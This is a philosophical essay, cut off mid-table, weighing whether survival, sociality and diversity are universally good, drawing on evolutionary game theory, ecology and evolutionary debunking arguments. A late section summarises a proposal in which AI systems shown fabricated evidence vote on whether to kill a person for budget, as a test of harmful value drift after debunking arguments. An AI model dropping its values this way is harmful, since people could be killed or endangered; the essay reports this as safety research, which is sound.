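In August 1930 the last 36 inhabitants of St Kilda, a group of islands far off the west coast of Scotland, left at their own request. They had lived largely on seabirds caught on the cliffs, and life had become too hard for so few people. They settled in several places on the mainland, and their way of life ended.

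With a few changes, the case sets all three values against each other. Suppose that the islanders have three options for the coming winter:

- They can move into separate households across the mainland. Everyone will live, but the community will break up and its customs will disappear.
- They can move together to a crowded town, where they will remain neighbours. Their customs will disappear here too, and a few of them will probably die of infections they have never met before.
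- Six volunteers can stay behind to keep the old way of life going while the rest leave. This will split up families, and the volunteers may not survive the winter.

Survival favours separate households, sociality favours the town, and diversity favours leaving the volunteers behind. If all three values were overriding, the islanders would have to do three incompatible things. If all three are pro tanto good, there is a reason to choose each option and a real loss in choosing it, but we still don't know which is best. Ross thought that no formula settles such conflicts and people must use their judgment. Two sensible people could agree that all three values matter and still give the islanders conflicting advice.

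Most people would also want to know what the islanders preferred, and would think it wrong to force six people to stay for the sake of diversity or to leave for the sake of their health. That judgment is at least as firm as any of the three claims, and it does not follow from them.

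## What evolutionary models show about survival, cooperation and variety

Some defenders of the three claims prefer mathematical arguments to intuitions about hermits and last trees. In models of evolution, cooperation can spread among individuals that help only when helping benefits them, and several types can coexist indefinitely. These results show only which traits spread under stated conditions, so they don't prove that sociality and diversity are good.

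### What a selection model contains

A selection model has four parts: a list of types, a rule for who meets whom, a payoff for each type in each kind of meeting, and a rule that uses the payoffs to calculate each type's share of the next generation. The types can be genes, customs that people copy from one another, or computer programs. A common rule for calculating the next generation, the replicator dynamics, multiplies each type's share of the population by its payoff divided by the average payoff. If a type makes up a fifth of the population and has a payoff of 6 when the average is 5, its next share is 0.2 × 6/5, or 24 per cent.

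"Payoff" here means success at being copied. A type of bacterium that spreads faster by killing its host has a high payoff.

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price defined when a strategy is stable in such a model. Suppose nearly everyone follows one strategy and a few newcomers follow another. The common strategy is evolutionarily stable if it does better against itself than the newcomers' strategy does against it. If the two do equally well, the common strategy must do better against the newcomers' strategy than that strategy does against itself. Stability therefore means that rare newcomers die out, whether or not those who follow the common strategy live well.

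A model's result follows from its assumptions as strictly as a theorem does, but the assumptions may not describe anything real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that a modeller can produce nearly any result by adjusting the rules and the starting population. Using a model to explain human cooperation therefore also requires evidence that humans evolved under the conditions it assumes.

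### Survival, and when selection favours death

"What persists is what was good at persisting" is close to a tautology if "good at persisting" only means "likely to persist". It then means only that the things that were likely to last mostly did, which is true of minerals as well as animals. Nearly all the uranium on Earth is uranium-238, largely because uranium-235 decays about six times faster, but this does not show that slow decay is morally good.

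The claim that survivors are good at surviving becomes informative once it names the trait that helped them. In 1977 a drought on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major left mostly large, hard seeds, and biologists found that finches with deeper beaks were more likely to survive. This could have turned out to be false, so it is real knowledge about beaks and seeds, but it doesn't show that survival is morally good. The phrase "good at" doesn't make the claim a moral one either, since a person can be good at forging cheques.

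A simple model shows how selection can favour an early death, as it does in the octopus. One type of plant lives through the winter and adds two seedlings each year, so each plant becomes three. Another type puts all its resources into its seeds and dies, leaving four seedlings. If the two types start in equal numbers, the type that dies outnumbers the type that lives by almost 18 to 1 after ten years. If the dying plants left only two seedlings each, the long-lived type would take over instead.

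What selection favours also depends on whether cells or bodies are competing. In a human embryo, cells between the developing fingers die, which helps the fingers separate. A cancer cell does not respond to the signals that would make a healthy cell die, so it spreads within the body until the body dies. Selection among cells favours the cancer, while selection among bodies favours cells that die when signalled to. If "survival is good" were based on what selection favours, the tumour's survival would be good as well as the patient's.

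*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) describes traditional societies under chronic scarcity that abandoned or killed old people to save food for those more likely to keep the group going. It concludes that there is no single universal morality beyond limiting suffering and keeping society viable. This doesn't follow, because even if killing the old helped a group survive, that wouldn't show that the killing was right for that group or that survival is good. A believer in universal moral truth can still say that the killing was wrong, or that it was a terrible choice which starvation excused.

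### Hamilton's rule

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. In the notation of *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, the condition is

*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is what the helper loses in reproduction, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Suppose that helping costs 1 and gives the relative 3. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so the sum is 1.5 − 1, which is positive, and genes for helping spread. For half-siblings *r* is 1/4, the sum is 0.75 − 1, and they don't.

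Relatives tend to carry the same genes, so a gene that causes an animal to help its relatives can spread through their offspring. Hamilton's measure of this, inclusive fitness, takes the effect of a behaviour on the relative's reproduction, multiplies it by their relatedness, *r*, and subtracts what the helper loses (*Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, 2013). This accounts for insects that never breed, such as the sterile worker ants described in *Evolution of Cooperation*, which help the queen pass on genes they share with her. It also explains the honeybee's fatal sting, because a worker has few or no offspring of her own to lose.

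Biologists still argue about how much Hamilton's rule explains. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, its most general form covers every case of natural selection, including cases where the individuals are unrelated, so it may explain little about social life in particular.

Hamilton's rule would be a strange moral principle. Under it, people should give up 1 unit of benefit to give a full brother 3, but not to give a half-brother or a neighbour the same. Few people think the strength of a half-brother's claim to help depends on whether his relatedness, *r*, is above a third.

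### Why tit-for-tat resists cheats

Unrelated individuals need a reason other than kinship to help each other. In the donation game, two players each decide whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. If they play only once, refusing leaves each player 1 point better off, whatever the other does. Both then get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had helped.

Now suppose that after every round there is a chance *w* that they play another. A player who uses tit-for-tat helps in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's last move. The expected number of rounds is 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *w*). Two tit-for-tat players earn 2 in every round, so each expects 2/(1 − *w*). A constant defector, who never helps, gets 3 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing after that. Tit-for-tat does at least as well as defection when

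2/(1 − *w*) ≥ 3, which gives 2 ≥ 3 − 3*w*, and so *w* ≥ 1/3.

If the chance of meeting again is above one third, a few defectors in a population of tit-for-tat players do worse than everyone else and die out. At exactly one third, they do equally well. In general, if the helper loses *c* and the recipient gains *b*, the threshold is *c*/*b*. Hamilton's rule sets the same threshold for relatedness.

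But a population of defectors is stable too. A single tit-for-tat player among them loses 1 in the first round against each opponent and gains nothing. If *w* is 0.9, tit-for-tat starts to spread only when it makes up more than 1/18 of the population, because its players then meet each other often enough. So the same game can end in general cooperation or in none, depending on the initial share of tit-for-tat players.

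The result also requires players to recognise each other and remember what happened. They must not make mistakes, because one accidental refusal between two tit-for-tat players starts a series of alternating retaliations. They also must not know which round will be the last. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that when both players know the number of rounds, the only equilibrium in this kind of game is never to cooperate. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Both players refuse in the last round because no later round can be affected. Cooperating in the second-last round therefore can't secure cooperation in the last, so both refuse then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

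Even tit-for-tat's success may not last. In a population of tit-for-tat players, those who always help do exactly as well as everyone else, so they can become common by chance. Defectors can then exploit them.

### The folk theorem and exploitation

Tit-for-tat is one of a vast number of arrangements that repeated play can sustain. The folk theorem describes them. (It got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it.) Each player has a minimax payoff, the lowest average that the others can hold them to. In the donation game this is 0, since a player who never helps cannot lose anything, and a partner who never helps gives them nothing. The theorem then says:

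*Any possible set of average payoffs that gives every player more than their minimax payoff can be an equilibrium, if the players care enough about the future.*

In the proof of the basic version, everyone follows an agreed pattern of play that produces the payoffs. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever. The player gains once but loses in every later round, so departing isn't worth it for a player who is patient enough. Fudenberg and Maskin proved stronger versions, in which carrying out the punishment is also in the punishers' interest.

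Suppose that helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other person 3. Ann helps Bob in every round, and Bob helps Ann in two rounds out of five. Over five rounds, Ann loses 5 points and receives 6, a net gain of 1, while Bob loses 2 and receives 15, a net gain of 13. If both had always helped, each would have gained 10. Ann may know that she is being exploited, but if she refuses to help, Bob will never help her again and she will gain nothing more. As long as another round is likely enough, this arrangement is an equilibrium in the same sense as mutual help.

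Rules that benefit nobody can last too. For example, a village could sustain a rule that everyone must wear a green hat on Tuesdays by punishing anyone who doesn't, and anyone who fails to punish them. So the theorem can't single out one morality, but it can explain why a rule lasts once people have it, whether the rule is fair, exploitative or pointless.

Adding selection narrows the possible outcomes, but more than one remains. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a game in which two people each demand some of a cake with ten slices. They get what they asked for if the demands add up to ten or less, and nothing otherwise. Skyrms ran the replicator dynamics from many random starting populations. In about 62 per cent of them, everyone ended up demanding five slices.

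In one of the other outcomes, two thirds of the population demand four slices and one third demand six. Those who demand four always get them. Those who demand six succeed only when they meet someone who demands four, so they also average four. A newcomer who demands a fair five gets it two thirds of the time and averages 3⅓, so the demand for five dies out. Everyone would average five if they all demanded five, but anyone who switches alone ends up with less.

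Fair division becomes almost certain if people are somewhat more likely to meet others of their own type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means random meetings and 1 means people meet only their own type. This condition is plausible for small communities and gives a decent explanation of why many people find equal shares natural.

Critics say that such models can reach moral conclusions only by assuming moral premises without stating them. The encyclopedia answers that the models openly include a normative premise, because the theory of rational choice holds that agents try to serve their own interests as well as they can. Norms like fair division can then follow from that premise. I think this reply concedes most of the critics' point. Asking for half serves a person's interests only where most other people do the same. Among the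 people who demand four and six slices, an unfair demand serves those interests better.

### When one side can destroy the other

Tit-for-tat depends on a cheated partner still being there to refuse help in the next round. Suppose Bob can destroy Ann without loss or risk to himself, and would then collect *g* per round from her land for as long as their partnership would have lasted. Cooperating with her is worth 2/(1 − *w*) to him, where *w* is the chance of another round, and destroying her is worth *g*/(1 − *w*). So he does better by destroying her whenever *g* is greater than 2, no matter how likely another round is or how patient he is.

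Even if Ann's land is worth less than 2 per round, Bob can demand that she help him every time and give her nothing back. If he couldn't destroy her, she could refuse and end up with 0. Since he can, she does better to help if she would rather lose 1 per round than be destroyed. Bob's threat is believable because her land is worth more to him than a partner who refuses to help.

Kehagias (2023), in *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel*, analyses a game in which two players may each try to kill the other by shooting in every turn. A player earns 1 for each turn alive and nothing for killing. Among strategies that ignore earlier turns, there are only two equilibria: neither player ever shoots, or both always do. If each shot hits half the time and players value each turn at 90 per cent of the one before, the game is worth 10 to each player when neither ever shoots and about 4.2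 when both always do. Peace is also an equilibrium when each player threatens to keep shooting forever once the other has shot.

This threat works because a first shot can miss and the target can shoot back. If the attacker never missed, or the target had no gun, shooting first would carry no risk. The attacker would also gain nothing by shooting, so the target would survive only if the attacker happened not to shoot, and even the smallest reward for killing would tip the choice towards shooting. Sornette and colleagues similarly think nuclear deterrence has lasted because states expect immediate punishment for breaking it, even though it is not the best arrangement for everyone.

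Caring about the future can even make conflict worse. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, modeled conflict over time. In their model, the parties waste more resources when they value the future more and when fighting is more effective. Valuing the future can have this effect when winning now brings an advantage in every later period, because patient parties value that advantage most.

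In Khodarinova and Webb's model, described in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, players can leave a partner and live alone. Cooperation does better than in the standard game if the reward for living alone is moderate. If the reward were very high, nobody would need a partner, and if it were very low, leaving even a bad partner would make a player worse off.

The usual results about cooperation apply to parties who will probably meet again, can tell each other apart and cannot easily get rid of one another. In these models, Bob has less reason to treat Ann well when she is at his mercy, although most people would say that his duties to her are then stronger.

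### Selection that removes variety and selection that keeps it

If one type always does better than another, selection removes variety. Suppose a new type leaves 10 per cent more offspring than the old one, however common each is. If it starts as 1 per cent of the population, it passes 99 per cent after 97 generations, and the old type is dying out. Only new mutations or newcomers from elsewhere can bring variety back.

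Variety can last when each type does better the rarer it is. The standard example is the hawk-dove game of Maynard Smith and Price, in which two animals compete for a prize. Hawks fight until they win or get hurt, while doves retreat from hawks and share with other doves. If the prize adds 2 offspring and an injury takes away 4, a hawk that meets another hawk has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, an average of −1.

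| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk's payoff | −1 | 2 |
| Dove's payoff | 0 | 1 |

If a share *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk earns −*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 3*p*, on average. A dove earns 1 − *p*. The two are equal when 2 − 3*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/2. When fewer than half are hawks, hawks earn more than doves and their share grows, and when more than half are hawks, they earn less and their share shrinks. The population therefore settles at half hawks and half doves.

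This mixture is stable, but the animals do worse in it than in a population of doves, averaging 1/2 instead of 1. A quarter of all meetings are fights between hawks, and each fight causes an injury. A population of only doves would not last, because a single hawk among them would earn 2 and its type would spread. The mixture exists only because an injury takes away more than the prize adds. If an injury took away only 1, hawks would do better against both types and would replace the doves.

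The game doesn't guarantee different kinds of animal. A population of identical animals that each fight half the time and retreat half the time is also stable, and has the same number of fights.

R. A. Fisher found a real case of this kind of selection in 1930, when he tried to explain why many species have about as many males as females even though most males never mate. Northern elephant seals are one such species. If males were scarce, the average male would have more offspring than the average female, so parents who had more sons would have more grandchildren. The reverse would hold if females were scarce. Selection therefore keeps the numbers about equal, even though a population with fewer males could raise just as many pups.

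Rare strains of influenza gain a similar advantage, because fewer people are immune to them, so selection also preserves variety that hardly anyone wants.

### Does diversity make ecosystems stable?

The practical case for diversity usually relies on another idea, that varied ecosystems are more stable. Many ecologists took this for granted until 1972, when the physicist and ecologist Robert May showed that in a simple model the opposite was true. Each of *S* species in the model returns to its normal numbers if the others leave it alone. A fraction *C* of all pairs affect each other, in random directions and with typical strength *σ*. For large communities, May found that the whole system almost certainly recovers from a small disturbance if

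*σ*√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly doesn't if the left side is greater than 1. For example, if the strength is 0.2 and a quarter of the pairs interact, the limit is about 100 species. Adding more species, more connections or stronger effects pushes the system towards collapse.

After May's result, ecologists had to explain what makes diverse communities stable, instead of assuming that diversity is enough. The result did not prove that real rainforests are fragile, since real species don't interact at random.

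They also had to define "stable". May asked whether a community returns to balance after a small disturbance. Field ecologists more often measure how little a community's total output, such as its plant growth, varies from year to year. *Opposing diversity–stability relationships within versus between aquatic producers and consumers* calls these fundamentally different properties and says mounting evidence links biodiversity to the second. Much of that evidence comes from plants in grasslands and forests, which form only one level of the food chain.

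If several equally productive species rise and fall independently, their good and bad years partly cancel out, so their total output is steadier than that of a single species. The relative variation of the total is that of a single species divided by the square root of the number of species, so four species together vary half as much as one, and a hundred vary a tenth as much. If they all suffer in the same dry years, the benefit disappears. *Multiple Stability Mechanisms Act Independently or in Concert* lists this averaging among several possible mechanisms, along with species responding at different times and diverse communities producing more in total. It also lists a mechanism that makes output less steady, in which species with certain traits dominate the community.

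Recent field evidence mostly supports diversity in this sense. Rodrigues, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross‐Taxa Analysis of Long‐Term Data Reveals a Positive Biodiversity‐Stability Relationship*, found that the link between biodiversity and stability holds across several groups of organisms, though the reasons differ between groups. In a large forest experiment, *Scaling biodiversity-stability relationships from populations to meta-communities across trophic levels* found generally stabilising effects among both plants and the animals that eat them. A greater variety of plant-eaters made the plants more stable. However, *Counteracting Cascades Challenge the Heterogeneity—Stability Relationship* reports a field study in which more varied surroundings increased biodiversity, and so stability, but also weakened the stabilising effects of dominant species and consumers, leaving no net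 gain in stability.

Communities with more species can be less resistant to sudden change. Kunze, Striebel and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability* that there is "no universal diversity–stability relationship". They cite earlier experiments in which plant communities with more species resisted drought less well, and microbial communities with more species resisted warming less well but varied less over time.

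Kunze and colleagues also ran an experiment on five species of microscopic algae from the North Sea. They grew the species alone and in groups of two, four and five, then exposed them to rising temperatures, fluctuating temperatures or both. They predicted each mixture's stability from how its species coped alone, then compared the prediction with the stability they measured. On average, the mixtures were more stable than predicted. But the gain was greatest with two species, and under steadily rising temperatures the mixtures with the most species were less stable than predicted. The particular species in a mixture often mattered more than the number of species.

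A conservationist can reasonably conclude that losing species often makes an ecosystem's output less reliable. Diversity therefore has instrumental value when people or animals depend on that output, the species respond differently to bad years, and variety helps against the expected threat. This is no reason to want variety in an ecosystem that would be better if it changed. For example, fertiliser washing into a shallow lake can turn it murky with algae, which shade out the plants that kept the water clear. The lake can stay murky for years after the fertiliser stops, and people who want clear water sometimes have to remove most of the fish to get it back.

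## Whether evolution discredits the belief that survival is good

Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody once gave you a pill that makes people believe this. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses this example, adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, to explain how the origin of a belief can undermine it. Once you learn about the pill, you have no good reason to hold the belief until you check it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia.

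In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. If selection would have led people to believe that survival is good whether or not it was, then the belief's seeming obvious to almost everyone may be no evidence that it is true. This is a problem for anyone who supports the three claims with intuitions about cases.

### Street's dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) uses the argument against realists, who think that some things are good independently of anyone's attitudes.

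The first premise is that selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. An animal that treated danger as a reason to go closer would run off cliffs and seek out its predators, and so leave few descendants. Across cultures, people tend to think they have reason to do what helps them survive, to help their families and to return favours. Hardly anyone thinks a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it. Biologists can explain this pattern, because the common judgments lead people to act in ways that leave them more descendants.

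In Street's account, selection acted on older urges that need no language, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and human judgments later grew out of urges like these. Street does not claim that anyone inherits the belief "survival is good" itself. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might think our own survival was good only when it helped the colony. Street accepts that this history is partly speculative, and asks what follows if its outline is right.

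Realists then have to explain how selection is related to moral truth. If they say there is no relation, Street argues, our beliefs about value could be true only by luck, just as a boat steered by the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. A realist could hope that centuries of careful thought have corrected these beliefs. Street answers that people can assess a value judgment only by relying on other value judgments, which selection also influenced.

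Realists could instead say that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Derek Parfit suggested something like this when he compared our ability to respond to reasons with the cheetah's speed. Street treats the suggestion as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a simpler one is better. People who value their survival stay away from cliffs, so they leave more descendants. The value judgment works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove, and we can explain why it spread without assuming that it is true. A belief about a tiger is different, because running away helps only if there is a tiger.

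The simpler hypothesis also explains beliefs that many realists reject. People have a deep tendency to think that outsiders deserve less than members of their own group. This tendency could have helped our ancestors reproduce, but few realists would say that they had recognised a moral truth.

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the idea that natural selection tracked moral truth and argues that the three main objections to it fail. But a fear of cliffs helps people survive whether or not survival is good, so a defender of this idea still has to say what the goodness of survival adds to the evolutionary explanation of our belief that survival is good.

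Moral insight could also be a by-product of general intelligence. Humans can do astrophysics, for example, even though selection didn't favour our ancestors for doing it. Street replies that astrophysics extends a simpler ability to understand our surroundings, which did help our ancestors. Realists would have to identify a similar basic ability to recognise moral truths and explain how it arose.

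Street extends her challenge to naturalists such as Richard Boyd, who identify goodness with some natural property. Selection could well have helped us detect natural properties, but these naturalists use their existing value judgments to work out which property goodness is. Street therefore asks how selection is related to the truth about which property that is.

Street concludes that realism is false and that what is good depends on what people value, once they have made their values consistent with one another and with the facts. On this view, "survival is good" can still be true for us, but a reasoning creature that valued its own life only for its use to its colony would not be mistaken. Accepting Street's solution therefore means giving up the idea that the claim is true for every agent, whatever that agent wants.

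### Enoch's third-factor reply

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, offers realists a way out. He accepts that moral truths had no influence on selection, but he denies that only luck could then make our beliefs true. His argument is roughly this:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favoured creatures that pursued survival, and so gave them attitudes in favour of it.
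3. Therefore, selection pushed our beliefs about value at least some way towards the truth.

Philosophers call this a third-factor reply, because a third thing, here the goodness of survival, links our beliefs to the moral truths even though neither caused the other. Enoch needs to assume only that survival usually makes other good things possible for creatures like us. Survival does not have to be good for its own sake, and some evil creatures may be better dead. Once people have some true beliefs about value, they can use them to correct their other beliefs about it.

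"Survival is good" is a premise of Enoch's argument, so the argument cannot prove it. If we replace the premise with "survival is bad", the same facts about selection imply that it pushed our beliefs away from the truth. We cannot use biology to decide between the two premises. Enoch is explaining how realists could have moral knowledge if survival is good. Anyone who cites him as deriving the goodness of survival from evolution mistakes his premise for his conclusion.

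The premise that survival is good may also need to cover more than survival. Selection favours the spread of genes, which can require an early death, as it does in the octopus and the honeybee. As Vavova notes in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Enoch allows the premise to cover reproductive success, or whatever else evolution "aims" at. This broader premise is much less obvious than the claim that survival is good, since it would also count the success of male lions that kill cubs as good.

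A coincidence also remains, since what selection promotes happens to be good. Enoch replies that one coincidence is better than many, and doubts that selection could have promoted anything very different. That is an improvement, but the remaining coincidence is the claim that the debunker questions.

### Is the reply circular?

Street calls these replies "trivially question-begging". Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, gives a principle that explains why. If evidence suggests that one of your abilities is unreliable, you should estimate its reliability without using that ability. Someone who learns that a drug may have damaged their mathematical reasoning can use what they know about drugs, but can't reassure themselves by doing sums and finding that the answers look right. Koon compares a realist who relies on moral intuitions here to an astrologer who says the stars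 confirm that her horoscopes are accurate. Enoch's reply is more sophisticated, but it also assumes something about morality when our moral judgment is in doubt.

Realists answer that people defend perception in the same way. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we trusted none of our senses, we would have nothing to check them with, not even evolutionary theory, which rests on observation. The usual reason for trusting induction, meaning reasoning from past cases to new ones, is that it has worked so far, which is itself an inductive argument. Parfit similarly argued that nobody can show that a clock is right without assuming something about what time it is. Vavova argues that if every belief needed support independent of everything in doubt, we would have to give up all our beliefs, for reasons unrelated to evolution.

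I think this comparison shows that circularity alone doesn't defeat Enoch's reply. But the case for perception is still stronger. When biologists explain why animals see well, they mention the things the animals see, because a monkey that misjudged the distance to a branch fell. People can also find faults in perception by using it, as they did when they discovered, by using their eyes carefully, that each eye has a blind spot.

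It is hard for Enoch's method to fail in this way. Someone could assume that it is somewhat good to favour one's own tribe, and then argue that selection pushed us towards this truth as well. Most realists would reject that premise because it conflicts with their other moral beliefs. That is reasonable, but it means they are using those other beliefs to choose the premise, and the account of selection adds no support.

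Debunkers also face a circularity problem. They rely on principles about when a belief is justified, and selection presumably influenced our views about those principles too. Koon replies that this would be a problem only for debunkers who are also realists about principles of reasoning.

### How much a debunker may assume

*Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* (Vavova, 2014) compares two people who might make you doubt that a wall is green. A sceptic points out that all your senses could be deceiving you, but has done no tests. An optometrist has tested your eyes and says that you are probably colour-blind. You may be entitled to ignore the sceptic, but you can't answer the optometrist by pointing at the wall and insisting that it is green.

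A debunker who wants to be more than a sceptic needs evidence of error. In Street's argument, that evidence is supposed to be a gap between the beliefs that help people reproduce and the beliefs that are true. But finding such a gap requires some idea of what is true, just as an optometrist needs to know the colours on the cards to find errors in someone's colour vision.

Vavova argues that this is a problem for debunkers. If nobody may assume anything about morality, it could be about anything, even throwing ourselves off cliffs. We then can't tell whether selection led us towards the truth or away from it, so we have no evidence of error. But if debunkers may assume that morality is about more than having descendants, realists should be allowed some assumptions too.

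Koon answers that if you learned a roulette wheel had picked your opinion on some subject, you would know the opinion was unreliable even if you knew nothing else about the subject. He argues that the evolution of our moral instincts resembles roulette in the relevant ways.

The example does show that we can discover a method is unreliable without knowing the right answers. But a European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, so if exactly one is right, the chance of a correct answer is 1 in 37. By contrast, nobody knows how many moralities are possible, or how likely selection was to produce each one. For survival in particular, selection is more like a rigged wheel, since animals that don't care about staying alive rarely last. If a wheel always stops at 17, that gives us no reason to think 17 is either right or wrong.

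Vavova suggests that realists start from the premise that pain is bad, which is less controversial than Enoch's premise. Some philosophers think that anyone who denied it would not be talking about morality at all. Street objects that pain is bad only because creatures mind it, and points to patients who, after taking certain drugs, report the same sensation but no longer mind it. A realist can accept this, since "it is bad for a creature to feel what it minds feeling" could still be true whatever anyone thinks about it. But "survival is good" would then need separate support, and for a patient dying in agony, the badness of pain counts against living longer.

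### Survival, sociality and diversity

Selection directly explains people's attachment to their own lives and their children's, but it explains some other beliefs about survival less well. No gene spreads today because it will help the species a million years from now, so the belief that humanity should last that long needs a further explanation, perhaps that people extend their concern for their children to later generations. The judgment that twenty years of dreamless sleep add nothing to a life goes against the urge to stay alive. The claim that continued life is good when it contains things worth having is therefore less exposed to debunking than the claim that survival is good whatever it contains.

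The belief that sociality is good is at least as open to the evolutionary objection. Hamilton's rule and the repeated donation game explain why people would care for relatives and return favours. Koon adds that our moral sense as a whole probably evolved mainly to promote cooperation in small groups of hunter-gatherers. If so, we judge the value of cooperation with an ability that exists because it made our ancestors cooperate, and it would be surprising if that ability had led us to think cooperation worthless.

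Impartial concern for strangers may be harder to discredit on evolutionary grounds. According to Dale and Saad, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines self-interested values but not universal benevolence, which selection does not favour in any obvious way. Critics can reply that universal benevolence might extend feelings that evolved for friends and relatives. Even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, their argument defends concern for the welfare of others but not the value of living in company, since a hermit can also care about others.

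A taste for diversity has no equally clear explanation. People get tired of eating the same food, which helps an omnivore obtain different nutrients, and curiosity may have led our ancestors to new places to live. These are tastes for variety in one's own experience. They might explain why people visit zoos, as Soulé thought, but not why anyone would value a beetle species that no human will ever see.

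The belief that diversity is good is still open to debunking, even though it avoids the charge that selection implanted it directly. Street points out that the dilemma applies to any cause that has shaped people's values extensively, if the best account of how it did so leaves out moral truth. If people value biodiversity because they grew up with nature documentaries, or because their friends do, their belief is no better supported than if they had inherited it.

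Enoch's reply is also harder to apply to diversity. Selection promotes survival, so he can assume that survival is good and explain how we came to believe it. To do the same for diversity, a realist would have to rely on the argument from resilience, which gives diversity only instrumental value.

### Choosing values for AI

Developers have to give AI systems values before philosophers settle this dispute. Dale and Saad argue that debunking matters whether developers try to give a system the correct values, the values people prefer, or the values that result from a fair procedure such as a vote. If the aim is to follow human preferences, people may not want a system to act on preferences that come from an evolved hostility to outsiders. If the aim is a fair vote, someone has to decide who takes part, and an evolved bias might be the only reason for leaving out digital minds.

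Debunking can also matter without proving any value false, because it makes people less sure of their values. On one view of moral uncertainty, people should act on the theory they find most credible, so losing confidence in that theory changes what they should do only if another becomes more credible. On a rival view, they should also consider how much is at stake if each theory is right, so even a small loss of confidence can change what they should do.

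An AI system might also change its values after encountering a debunking argument. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding such arguments, since a capable system could find them online or work them out. They recommend that systems err on the side of changing their values too little, because a bad response to debunking could make a safe system dangerous, while a good response would not make a dangerous system safe.

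Their proposed safeguard is a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. For example, they suggest training three copies of GPT-4 to respond as a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common sense. Testers would show them fabricated evidence that evolution gave humans the belief that premature death is bad, and that the belief has no connection to moral facts. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. If the vote had to be unanimous, one refusal would be enough to prevent the killing.

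This would protect people without anyone having to prove that survival is good. But it works only if the members make different mistakes, and three copies of one model may well make the same mistakes. Dale and Saad also acknowledge that doing nothing is not always safe, for example when a system is driving on a highway.

### How much confidence debunking removes

A simple calculation shows what debunking does to an intuition. Suppose that, before consulting your intuition, you think there is a 50 per cent chance that survival is good. You also think you would have the intuition with probability 0.95 if survival is good and 0.05 if it isn't. Having the intuition then raises your confidence to

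(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95 per cent.

Now you learn that selection would have given you the intuition with probability 0.99 whether or not survival is good. The intuition is then no longer evidence. By the same calculation, your confidence falls back to its starting point of 50 per cent, not to zero.

Biology doesn't determine what the starting point should be. If you have other reasons for thinking survival is good, and selection doesn't explain those away too, your belief can remain justified. If the intuition was your only reason, Koon would say your belief is no longer justified, while Vavova would say you still have no evidence against it. I think Koon is right about this case, because you can't keep citing an intuition you would have had whether or not survival is good. But this doesn't make "survival is bad" any more likely than it was before you consulted your intuition.

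Nobody has proved the three claims as universal truths, so there is no such proof for debunking to undermine. Debunking also doesn't affect the conditional proof that survival is useful to any agent that must stay alive to reach its goal, because that proof doesn't depend on anyone's feeling that survival is good.

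## What societies, the public and philosophers agree on

In 1690 John Locke wrote that almost every moral principle is slighted or condemned by some whole society. David Hume wrote nearly the opposite in 1751, that people in all nations and ages had esteemed friendship, fidelity, courage and justice. People who believe in universal moral truths often cite agreement between societies as evidence, though universal acceptance would not make the three claims universally true.

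### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used anthropological records to test their theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Using game theory, they identified seven such solutions: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting others' possessions. Bravery and deference count as cooperative because rivals can settle a dispute without a destructive fight if they display their toughness and give way to whoever is tougher. The theory predicts that no society considers any of the seven morally bad.

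Curry and colleagues took their evidence from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies. They used a sample of 60 societies from six regions. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived in each for over a year. They collected the paragraphs that the archive indexes under ethics or norms and found more by keyword search, for a total of 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources.

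Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three resolved their differences by discussion. They identified 962 moral judgments, 961 of them favourable.

| Behaviour | Passages in favour | Passages against | Societies with a passage in favour (of 60) |
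| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping the group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Bravery | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |
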